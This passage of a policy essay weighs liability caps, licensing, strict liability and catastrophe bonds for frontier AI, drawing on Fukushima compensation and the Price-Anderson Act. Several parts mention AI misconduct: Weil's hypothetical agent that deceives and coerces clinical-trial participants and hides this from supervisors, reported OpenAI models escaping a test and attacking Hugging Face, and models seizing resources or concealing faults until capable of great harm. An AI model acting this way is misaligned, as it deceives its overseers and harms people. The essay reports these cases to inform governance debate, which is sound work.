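3. The corporation passes the money to TEPCO, which pays the victims.
4. The corporation collects yearly contributions from TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities and returns its profits to the treasury.

Compensation for the Fukushima accident reached a very large number of people. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) shows about 3.6 million completed cases by April 2025, though one person can have more than one case. By comparison, insurers paid about 3,200 evacuation claims after Three Mile Island.

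By March 2026 the corporation had given TEPCO ¥11.5 trillion. Claims Journal (2022) describes the aid as no-interest loans, which is roughly right, except that TEPCO has no fixed repayment schedule. The nuclear utilities together contribute ¥194.6 billion a year ($1.2 billion), including ¥67.5 billion from TEPCO. TEPCO also owes a special contribution, which the corporation sets each year according to what the company can afford. This was zero for 2022, when high fuel prices caused a loss, ¥230 billion for 2023 and ¥40 billion for 2025.

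So far the treasury has recovered ¥3.58 trillion, a little under a third of what it advanced. The Board of Audit calculated that the treasury would recover the full ¥15.4 trillion by fiscal year 2050 if TEPCO's contributions rise as planned and the corporation makes ¥4 trillion by selling its TEPCO shares. The share sale requires an average price of ¥1,500, but the average in fiscal 2025 was ¥615. The Board calculated that if the share price and the special contribution stay where they are, repayment would last until 2065, more than half a century after the accident.

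TEPCO says in its plan that it cannot yet see a way to achieve the ¥4 trillion gain. The company has been looking for partners to bring in capital, and on December 4, 2026, Nippon.com reported that TEPCO might let outside firms take a majority stake in its non-nuclear business (*TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026)).

Taxpayers meanwhile pay the interest. This cost almost nothing while Japanese interest rates were at zero, and the total through March 2026 was ¥50.8 billion. At the average rate in March 2026, 1.287 percent, the Board expects interest to cost about ¥102 billion a year, twice the total for the previous fifteen years. The Board's repayment dates do not account for this interest.

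### What unlimited liability achieved

A company can be legally liable for an unlimited sum and still be unable to pay it. TEPCO was one of the largest utilities in the world, and it has needed public money for nearly all the compensation it has paid. In the Board's more hopeful projection, TEPCO eventually contributes ¥5.14 trillion, a third of the ¥15.4 trillion, and the rest comes from other utilities, the state and the sale of shares. TEPCO is also supposed to fund the decommissioning, so its total burden is much larger than its share of the compensation, but it could not have paid for both alone.

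Unlimited liability still gave the government leverage over TEPCO. The company legally owed the whole amount, so the government could rescue it on strict terms. The public corporation holds more than half of the votes in TEPCO, and shareholders have received no dividend since the accident. An American reactor owner would owe victims nothing beyond the cap, so Congress would have less bargaining power.

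The Japanese government has mainly acted as a lender after Fukushima, rather than bearing the final cost. It borrowed at low interest, paid victims early and is collecting from the industry over decades. Electricity customers probably bear much of the cost, and Obayashi and Hamada reported in 2016 that the higher estimates could raise power bills. The taxpayers' final share depends on interest rates and on Tepco's share price decades from now. The government took this role even though it did not owe victims damages, as the Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026).

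The lack of a cap also does not guarantee that victims get what they ask for. On September 2, 2026, an Osaka court awarded 221 evacuees about ¥90 million, all from TEPCO, according to Xinhua. They had sought ¥2.9 billion from TEPCO and the state, and they plan to appeal.

Japan's arrangement has one serious disadvantage compared with the American pool, which is that the government created the charge on other utilities only after the disaster. The charge could still raise money, but the utilities had no reason to expect it before 2011, so it could not have led them to press TEPCO for better tsunami defenses. American owners have known since 1975 that they would pay for one another's accidents.

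### Would an American accident cost as much?

Defenders of the American cap can reply that few American plants face a comparable tsunami, and that after 2011 the NRC required every plant to keep portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power. Japan also chose to compensate people broadly and to clean up land to a strict standard, so another country might spend less after the same release.

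Other differences point the opposite way. The wind carried most of the radioactive material released at Fukushima out over the Pacific, and the plant stood in a fairly rural area. An inland plant near a large city would have neither advantage.

Published American estimates of the worst accidents also exceed the current cap. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the property damage from its worst case at $14 billion, which is more than $90 billion in today's money. Sandia National Laboratories calculated in 1982 that the worst release from the now-closed Indian Point 3 reactor, north of New York City, could cost $314 billion, or roughly $1 trillion today. The Congressional Budget Office's example, described earlier, was a $500 billion accident. Even the lowest of these figures, in today's money, is more than five times the cap.

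They are all worst cases, however, and the studies rated them extremely unlikely. The 1975 study put the chance of its $14 billion accident at one in a billion per reactor each year. A meltdown can also cost the public little. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million because little radiation escaped, and the $16.3 billion fund would cover an accident a hundred times as costly. But while Justice Stewart dismissed an accident costing several times the cap as speculation in 1978, nobody can do so after Fukushima.

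To cover $86 billion, Congress would have to raise the maximum charge from $158 million to about $900 million per reactor. An owner with 17 reactors would then owe more than $15 billion for another company's accident, which could bankrupt it. A higher cap would therefore help victims only if owners had much longer to pay and somebody lent the money in the meantime, as Japan's government did.

### A Fukushima-sized fund for AI

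The table applies both sums to possible AI losses. The $3 billion loss is the earlier water-treatment example. The $30 billion outage and the $3 trillion recession are illustrative figures for events whose costs AIUC's report gives only as "tens of billions" and "several trillion".

| Loss | Size | Covered by $16.3 billion | Covered by $86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine in several cities' water | $3 billion | All | All |
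| Software outage like CrowdStrike's | $30 billion | 54% | All |
| Direct damage in AIUC's main scenario | $100 billion | 16% | 86% |
| Attack as costly as September 11 | $150 billion | 11% | 57% |
| Recession in AIUC's main scenario | $3 trillion | 0.5% | 3% |

A fund the size of Fukushima's bill would thus make the most difference for losses between about $16 billion and $100 billion, including those above $50 billion, for which AIUC expects private insurers to offer almost nothing. It would cover little of the damage from a severe pandemic started with a model's help, and it would be useless in the case of human extinction.

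The last row of the table overstates what a fund would owe, because courts do not normally award damages to everyone who loses work in a recession. The outage figure is partly overstated for the same reason, since many of the losses would be purely financial. Congress would have to decide which losses to cover before it could choose a sum. Japan compensates a broad range of losses, which is one reason its bill is so high.

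Five frontier developers would each owe about $17 billion to raise $86 billion, more than four times the $4 billion charge in the earlier example. Japan's method would make this easier by letting them pay over decades, but it depended on cheap borrowing. If the US government borrowed $86 billion at 4 percent, the interest would be $3.4 billion a year. Contributions would never repay the debt at either the Japanese rate of $1.2 billion a year or the $2.3 billion a year that American reactor owners would pay, because neither would cover the interest.

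The method also depends on companies still being in business in 2050 or 2065. TEPCO kept enough customers to keep contributing even with its reactors shut, but a newer company could replace an AI developer within a few years. If the government took shares in the developer that caused the disaster, as Japan did with TEPCO, those shares might never be worth what the government had paid the victims.

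Congress could reduce this risk by making the whole industry responsible for the debt instead of particular companies. Every firm that sold frontier models, including firms founded after the accident, would pay a share of its revenue until the government had recovered its money. New companies would object to paying for a disaster they had no part in, but if only today's developers owed the money, too few of them might survive a large enough accident to repay it.

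## Federal licensing as the precondition

The Price-Anderson Act relies on federal licensing at almost every step. Nobody can legally run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so after a reactor accident the NRC would know which companies to bill. Frontier AI developers need no comparable licence, so even if Congress copied the Act's insurance and liability cap for AI, it would have no way to make a developer take part.

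### What the reactor licence does

The licence identifies who must pay into the industry pool and makes insurance a condition of operating. The NRC can revoke the licence if an owner defaults. Licensees must also admit federal inspectors, who can examine equipment and records before any accident or lawsuit.

The NRC also attaches safety rules to the licence, such as the requirement after Fukushima to keep portable pumps and generators. These rules can require precautions that capped liability may not lead an owner to take. Suppose a sea wall would cost the owner of a single reactor $3 million a year and would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident with $86 billion of public losses, about the size of Fukushima's. The wall would save the public an expected $8.6 million a year. In such an accident, the owner would lose a plant worth perhaps $5 billion and pay about $166 million in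 charges, so the wall would save the owner an expected $0.5 million or so a year. The owner has little financial reason to build the wall, but the NRC can order it to.

### The measures closest to a licence

As of December 2026, no American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. Interest in requiring one grew in the spring, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair met leading banks to discuss the threats from Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) report that the model's announcement led even fairly laissez-faire people in the federal government and think tanks to consider preapproval, in which an agency must approve a model first.

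The most detailed bill began in June as a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office calls it the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a center in the Commerce Department would have licensed private organizations to audit them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter".

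In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office describes as part of the same framework. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed for the committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. Like the liability bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

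The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred trillion trillion. Its duties grow with the company's size over the previous three years:

| Developer | Threshold | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
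| Large | Also more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and precautions are good enough |

The bill therefore licenses the verifiers who inspect AI developers but only registers the developers themselves. A verifier could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, and would report to the government at least every six months. It would judge whether the developer's precautions reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

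The secretary could then order the developer to stop training, selling or using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, though the secretary could renew a final order on new evidence. Each day of noncompliance could cost $10 million, and a willful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

These are strong powers, but they put the burden of proof on the government rather than the developer. A reactor owner has to satisfy the NRC before starting the plant, which stays off if the NRC has serious doubts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can go ahead until the secretary finds an imminent danger, and the secretary has to justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. When nobody knows how dangerous a new model is, a licensing agency could withhold a license until it had more evidence, while the secretary might not have enough evidence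 to issue an order.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker alternative in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides some state laws.

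Other bills would have the Department of Energy test models before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make this testing mandatory for developers above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Their 2023 framework went further, calling for an independent body to license developers of advanced models. A bill in the 2023–2024 U.S. Congress proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, some chips and rented computing power.

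The ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs sponsored in the summer of 2026, would give federal experts some of the access that the NRC has, but only to test for nuclear dangers, such as an AI helping someone build a weapon. It would apply to developers that had invested $2 billion in AI over five years or used a very large amount of computing power. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio said the tests were "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026).

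The Trump administration has chosen an agreement with AI companies instead of licensing. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". A moral commitment cannot make a developer buy insurance or pay for a rival's accident. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, but the vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’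 executive order and industry accord*.

California, New York and Illinois have acted on frontier AI, but Congress has not. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would largely replace such rules with national ones, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the bill's targets. The bill would also stop states from requiring registration or any other approval before a model is trained or released, if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk. States would therefore lose the option of licensing developers to address that risk, and the bill does not create a federal licence instead.

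### Three substitutes for a licence

Congress could try to get the benefits of a licence through registration, compulsory insurance or government contracts instead. The table shows how far each would provide those benefits without further rules.

| What the reactor licence does | Registration | Proof of insurance before release | Conditions on government contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies who must pay | Yes, above the threshold | Only if someone finds the uninsured | Contractors only |
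| Makes insurance a condition of operating | No | Yes for release, but not for training | Contractors only |
| Punishes default | Fines or a court order | A ban on new releases | Loss of the contract |
| Gives inspectors access | No | If the insurer demands it | If the contract provides it |
| Sets safety rules | No | Indirectly, through the policy's terms | For the work the government buys |

Registration is the least burdensome of the three. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not train, release or run a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its addresses, contacts and main owners. A privately held company would have to name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. That would help victims or an industry pool find a wealthy parent company behind a poorly funded subsidiary. But the statement would not have to show that the developer has any insurance or could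 pay a judgment.

Congress could add both requirements in a few lines, but it would then have to raise the penalty. The bill's specific fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If catastrophe insurance cost a developer $50 million a year, paying the fine instead would save it more than $46 million a year. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, a more serious threat than the fine. A reactor owner already faces a threat of that kind, since losing its licence would cost it far more than the insurance does.

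Requiring proof of insurance before release would come closer to a licence, because an insurer could refuse to cover a careless developer. But it would also let insurers control who can enter the market. Specialist AI policies stop at about $50 million, so if Congress required $500 million, as it does for a nuclear site, a developer might be unable to release even a safe model. If Congress instead required only the coverage insurers already sell, the policy would cover only a tiny part of the losses from a catastrophe.

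Carpenter and colleagues suggest a way to estimate those losses before a disaster happens. Under the federal terrorism insurance program, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In another scenario the program modeled, an attack on nuclear plants caused losses of more than $240 billion, about fifteen times the Price-Anderson cap. Nearly all the insurers concerned reply, and the program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

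A similar exercise for AI would give Congress a better figure than James Ramey's midpoint between zero and a billion. But it would only show what a disaster might cost, and insurers would still have to guess how likely one was before they could set a premium.

The government would also need a way to catch developers that release models without insurance. This would be harder than detecting an unlicensed reactor, which the NRC could hardly overlook, because a company can put a model online in minutes. Congress could require cloud companies to check a developer's insurance certificate before renting it enough computing power to train a frontier model, although a developer with its own data centers could avoid this check.

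In 1966, Congress used nuclear indemnity contracts to make companies give up certain defenses. A federal agency could similarly use its purchasing contracts to set conditions for AI developers, buying services only from those that carried insurance, allowed inspections and agreed to contribute funds after an accident. A large state could do the same, because the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set their own purchasing rules.

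The weakness of relying on government contracts is that a developer can give them up. If it earns $20 billion a year and only $200 million of that comes from the government, refusing the conditions would cost it 1 percent of its revenue. It might prefer that to owing $4 billion for a rival's accident. If leaving an industry pool were this cheap, companies would probably leave just when they began to expect a large loss. Contracts would work much better for safety rules on the government's own uses of AI.

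### Developers and models that a licence could miss

An American licence would be hardest to enforce against foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese company that sold a frontier model to Americans would apparently have to comply. But if it had no offices or assets in the United States, it could ignore the fines. The NRC does not have this problem, because a reactor on American soil cannot be moved abroad.

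Congress could require a company that distributes a foreign model in the United States, such as a cloud provider, to hold the licence and the insurance for it. Customers would then have an American company to sue. This would not help if the foreign developer published its model weights and Americans downloaded them directly.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the industry pool should pay for accidents involving foreign models. If it did, American developers would be insuring competitors that contributed nothing and that they could not inspect. If it did not, victims' compensation would depend on where the model was developed, which they might not learn for months. Letting the pool pay victims first and then sue the foreign developer would be fairer to victims, but American developers would often bear the cost.

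Some foreign models may also derive from American ones. Caprio told the Deseret News that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had asked American chatbots millions of questions and recorded the answers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model would normally extend to later models trained largely on its outputs. However, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted with them, so it would not stop a foreign company that had copied the model on its own.

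Openly released models create the same difficulty at home. The NRC can stop a reactor by suspending its licence, but if a regulator suspends an AI developer's licence after the developer has published a model's weights, every downloaded copy still works. The decision before release therefore matters much more for an open model than for one the developer can switch off.

The law would also have to specify who holds the licence after a developer publishes a model's weights. An early New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act moved a developer's duties to a new owner only if the developer transferred all its intellectual property rights. A company that publishes weights does not normally transfer all its rights, so it would remain responsible under such a rule. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training when it measures a modified model, so a small firm that fine-tuned an open frontier model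 might also become a frontier developer. The firm would then have to report on the model before releasing it, but would have to register only if it also passed the revenue and spending thresholds.

A licence that applied only to public releases would not cover accidents inside a company. OpenAI was testing its own models when they attacked Hugging Face, and Subramanyam proposed his containment rules in response. The FRONTIER Act deals with this better than the testing bills. Under the act, large developers would send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the verifiers and emergency orders would cover models that customers had never used.

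Insurance should also begin before internal use. In 1956 Consolidated Edison's president would not load the reactor fuel until someone had solved the insurance problem, because the danger began at loading, before customers received any electricity. With AI, the danger may begin when a model first gets access to the internet or to the developer's own systems. A law could require a developer to notify the government before a very large training run and to be insured before giving the finished model that access.

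Small companies that grow quickly create another gap. The FRONTIER Act would require monthly checks against the thresholds and give a developer 90 days to register after it first qualified as large. That period seems reasonable for paperwork, but an uninsured developer could cause a disaster before it ended. An insurance requirement would need to take effect as the company approached the thresholds.

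A more serious problem is that a company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. A startup that had spent $8 billion on a frontier model for internal research but earned only $40 million would not have to register, even though it might be less able to pay for a catastrophe than an established company. The government could still issue an emergency order against the startup if someone reported the danger.

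The bill lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That protects small firms from an agency that wants more power. But if better training methods make dangerous models possible with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the agency would have to ask Congress for a new law. A licensing scheme could start with a high threshold and let the agency lower it after a public hearing.

### The case against licensing

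Licensing can protect the companies that already have licences. OpenAI or Google could hire a hundred people to prepare an application, while a startup might spend much of its first investment on lawyers and have no product to sell while it waited. Established companies would also know more about frontier models than the agency, so they would heavily influence its rules. A high spending threshold reduces the problem, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an application, but it exempts small companies with dangerous models.

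The more difficult objection is that licensing could be too slow for AI. A utility can plan around a licence review that takes years because it may run the reactor for decades. If approving each new AI model took six months, customers would be using old models, possibly with faults that the new ones had fixed. The NRC's record is not reassuring, since it took fifteen years to abandon its plan for new extraordinary nuclear occurrence criteria. Private verifiers might work faster, but the FRONTIER Act allows officials 180 days to write the rules for them and gives developers up to a year to hire one after the first suitable verifier is licensed.

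Licensing also faces a constitutional objection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that a model's weights or answers deserve the same protection, and that requiring permission to publish them is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech in advance. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system partly because it did not ensure a quick decision by a judge.

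The objection is stronger against some licences than others. An agency that refused a licence because of political opinions in a model's output would almost certainly lose in court. It would have a stronger case if it only required a company to have insurance and protect its weights, since those rules do not depend on the model's output. A ban on publishing weights would fall somewhere between, because weights convey little to a human reader but researchers use them to study how models work.

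An agency could license AI developers instead of approving each model. Much of the case against licensing, including Stetler's objection, concerns model-by-model approval. The agency would check a developer's insurance, ability to pay, security and willingness to admit inspectors, and the developer could then release new models without seeking permission for each one. This would supply most of what the liability regime needs, but not the last function of the reactor licence, which is deciding whether a particular machine is safe enough to turn on. Congress might therefore still want an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

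A license could also make it harder for victims to win in court. Some courts let nuclear companies defend themselves by citing federal radiation limits, and a licensed AI developer could similarly argue that the government's approval proves it was not careless. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that a license is no defense.

### A cap without a licence

Licensing is costly, but a liability cap without it may protect AI companies without requiring anything in return. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets causes $100 billion of damage. Without a cap, its victims could in principle recover $50 billion. If Congress capped its liability at $20 billion and did nothing else, the victims could recover $30 billion less and the company would have less reason to be careful.

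A $20 billion liability cap would not by itself help the victims of a developer with less money than that. Victims of a startup with $1 billion and no insurance would get at most $1 billion, with or without the cap. The nuclear cap gives the public something in return because licensees have to carry insurance and pay into a shared compensation pool. Chief Justice Burger also relied partly on licensing in his opinion upholding that cap.

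Congress could try to get the same result by offering the cap only to developers that volunteered for insurance and inspections. The FRONTIER Act would make a similar offer to verifiers, giving only licensed ones immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Rich developers might volunteer, because a $20 billion cap could save them from losing far more.

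A startup with $1 billion would probably refuse to join a voluntary scheme. It cannot lose more than it has, so a $20 billion liability cap is worth nothing to it, while the insurance and inspections would cost it money. Such a scheme would therefore tend to leave out the developers whose victims most need the insurance, and only a legal duty to take part would bring them in.

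## The rival proposal of strict liability without a cap

The main rival to a nuclear-style regime would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm and set no limit on what they owe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued for this since 2024. He would borrow parts of the Price-Anderson Act, but not its liability cap.

### The case against a cap

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected cost to the public is $200 million a year. If the law capped liability at $20 billion, the developer's expected cost would be only $20 million a year, so it would expect to lose money by spending $50 million a year to remove the danger. Without the cap, a developer able to pay the full damages would expect to save money by taking the same precaution.

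Unlike the utilities of the 1950s, frontier developers have raised huge sums without asking for a liability cap first. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that an industry able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power can also afford premiums proportional to its risks. He thinks a company that cannot afford the premium for its current practices should slow down or change direction.

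AI benefits many people who never pay the developer, and a defender of the cap could argue that the public should therefore carry some of the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments can reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. A cap is a poorly targeted subsidy by comparison, because it is worth most to companies whose models could do the most damage.

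Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make very capable AI safe. This is a good argument against copying the cap, because capped liability gives reactor owners little reason to take some precautions, and American law relies on the NRC to require them.

Weil wants strict liability because courts ask only narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip justified the risk of driving a heavy SUV. A court might similarly ask whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have waited six months for better ones. Weil would treat training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Developers would then have a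 reason to look for new precautions.

Mark Geistfeld, who is working on AI liability for the American Law Institute, warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. He argues that it would duplicate insurance and raise its total cost, perhaps by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is strongest against strict liability for everyday injuries, because a law limited to catastrophes would expand liability much less.

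### Damages for near misses

Removing the cap does not help with disasters that would bankrupt the developer anyway. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes a new use for punitive damages, which courts normally award on top of compensation to punish very bad conduct. If a model did limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for the catastrophe it had risked as well as the actual harm.

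In Weil's example, an AI agent runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the agent carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk had an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. Weil has suggested that some of the money could go elsewhere.

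His post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected cost of the uninsurable risk, here $2 billion. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's loss and C<sub>T</sub> is the total loss that courts can compensate. Here, C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub> is one hundredth for each participant. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much preventing this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by 10 percent. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of E<sub>P</sub> across all the injuries.

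Suppose the agent's deception hurt 50 of the participants and a simple arithmetic error in the dose hurt the other 50. Fixing the arithmetic would not help prevent a catastrophe, so the people hurt by the error would get no punitive damages. The 50 hurt by the deception would get $40 million each, and the company would still pay $2 billion.

The example leaves out the chance that no near miss ever happens. If the company expected only a 10 percent chance of one, its expected punitive damages would be $200 million, a tenth of the risk it had imposed on the public. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected damages to match that risk. That is about the most insurance any one company can buy, so if near misses were any rarer, the required award might be impossible to collect.

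Weil recognizes this limit. He calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten near misses they could account for only ten times that loss. If the largest insurable loss were $20 billion, punitive damages could account for harms up to $20 trillion in the first case and $200 billion in the second. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so $200 billion would be far too low for a pandemic of that size.

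Legislators would also have to change how courts value a death. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that almost no state counts the value of a victim's life to the victim. Relatives can claim for their own losses, and the estate for medical bills, lost wages and pain before death. Taken literally, these rules would set damages for sudden, painless human extinction at zero.

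### Trout's objections

Trout objects that this use of punitive damages is unprecedented and might violate constitutional due process. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the victim's loss. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

Weil has answered most of Trout's points, often in reply to other critics. He accepts that courts are unlikely to make this change and wants legislation instead. A state could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. A statute would also give developers fair warning of what they might owe, which would help with due process, but a court might still find the multiple too high. He also concedes that when legislatures change liability law, they almost always make it harder to sue.

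Trout also expects juries to improvise their estimates of catastrophic risk, and expects those estimates to vary widely. Developers might then decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety research. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks before the model fails, whereas a jury will have seen how it failed. He thinks rough estimates are acceptable as long as juries do not consistently set them too high or too low.

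However, rough estimates can weaken deterrence even if they are right on average. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, but juries are equally likely to award nothing or $4 billion. A company with $3 billion in assets could lose no more than that, so its expected payment would be only $1.5 billion. The problem would be worse for startups, which could pay even less of a high award.

Trout would rather charge developers a fee in advance, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Weil doubts that anyone can measure a model's danger well enough before release, and does not want to charge careful and careless developers the same amount for models of the same size. He points out that if officials could measure the danger that well, they could simply decide which models to allow.

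The most damaging objection is that suitable cases may be hard to find. Weil suggests that an AI system might try to seize resources and fail, or might reveal its faults early because it cares only about a short-term goal. OpenAI's models did something close to this when they broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Weil thinks the same failures (weakened safeguards and breached containment) would be part of the worst scenarios. But a more capable model might behave well until it could do enormous damage, leaving no smaller case to bring to court.

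Developers might also prevent the visible near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says that courts should give heavy weight to the link between the particular injury and the larger risk. That would direct awards to the right cases, but there would be no such cases if developers had learned to avoid all the near misses that lead to them.

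### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
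- more than $1 billion of property damage

Under the bill, the deaths and injuries can come from one event or build up over 12 months, so it could cover some of the slow harm that the nuclear definition misses. It would not cover Weil's clinical trial example, in which only 100 people are injured, and it does not provide for punitive damages for near misses.

Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, argues that proving either is impossible when the evidence is inside the developer's labs. A developer could not defend itself by claiming that the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them.

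Deployers, cloud hosts, end users and universities would be exempt from these claims unless they were frontier developers or belonged to the same controlled group as one. In the earlier water-treatment example, victims could sue only the frontier developer under the bill, even though a small software firm had made the model more dangerous. They could still sue that firm or the water company for negligence, because the bill leaves existing law in place.

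The bill channels the new claims to developers without capping them, which shows that Congress could copy one feature of the nuclear regime without the other. Japan also channels liability to reactor operators without a cap, although TEPCO needed public money to pay its victims. Because the bill's channeling is only partial, other companies would still need insurance against ordinary lawsuits, and the bill would not achieve the savings Trout expects from making one company exclusively liable.

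A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model, or any model derived from it, for five years after release. The bill leaves unclear whether the developer's liability ends then, because the general rule also covers developers that release weights and has no time limit.

The bill would void contracts that make other businesses cover a developer's liability under it. This would protect small customers with little power to negotiate. It would also prevent the useful agreement described earlier, in which the water company would repay part of any damages if it did not have an employee approve dosing changes.

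The bill's largest gap is that it does not require insurance, so victims of a poorly funded startup might recover little.

### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modeled on those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The bonds would raise more money by borrowing it from investors before a disaster.

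Investors would put money into a separate company set up for the purpose, which would keep it in safe assets. The AI developer would pay them a yearly return, like an insurance premium. If a specified disaster happened, the company would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Unlike a retrospective assessment, this money would still be available if every AI developer went bankrupt after the accident.

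The bond contract would have to define the disaster that triggers payment. A court's award of damages would be an accurate trigger but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not coincide with real harm. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a set total, though that would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside after a measurable failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

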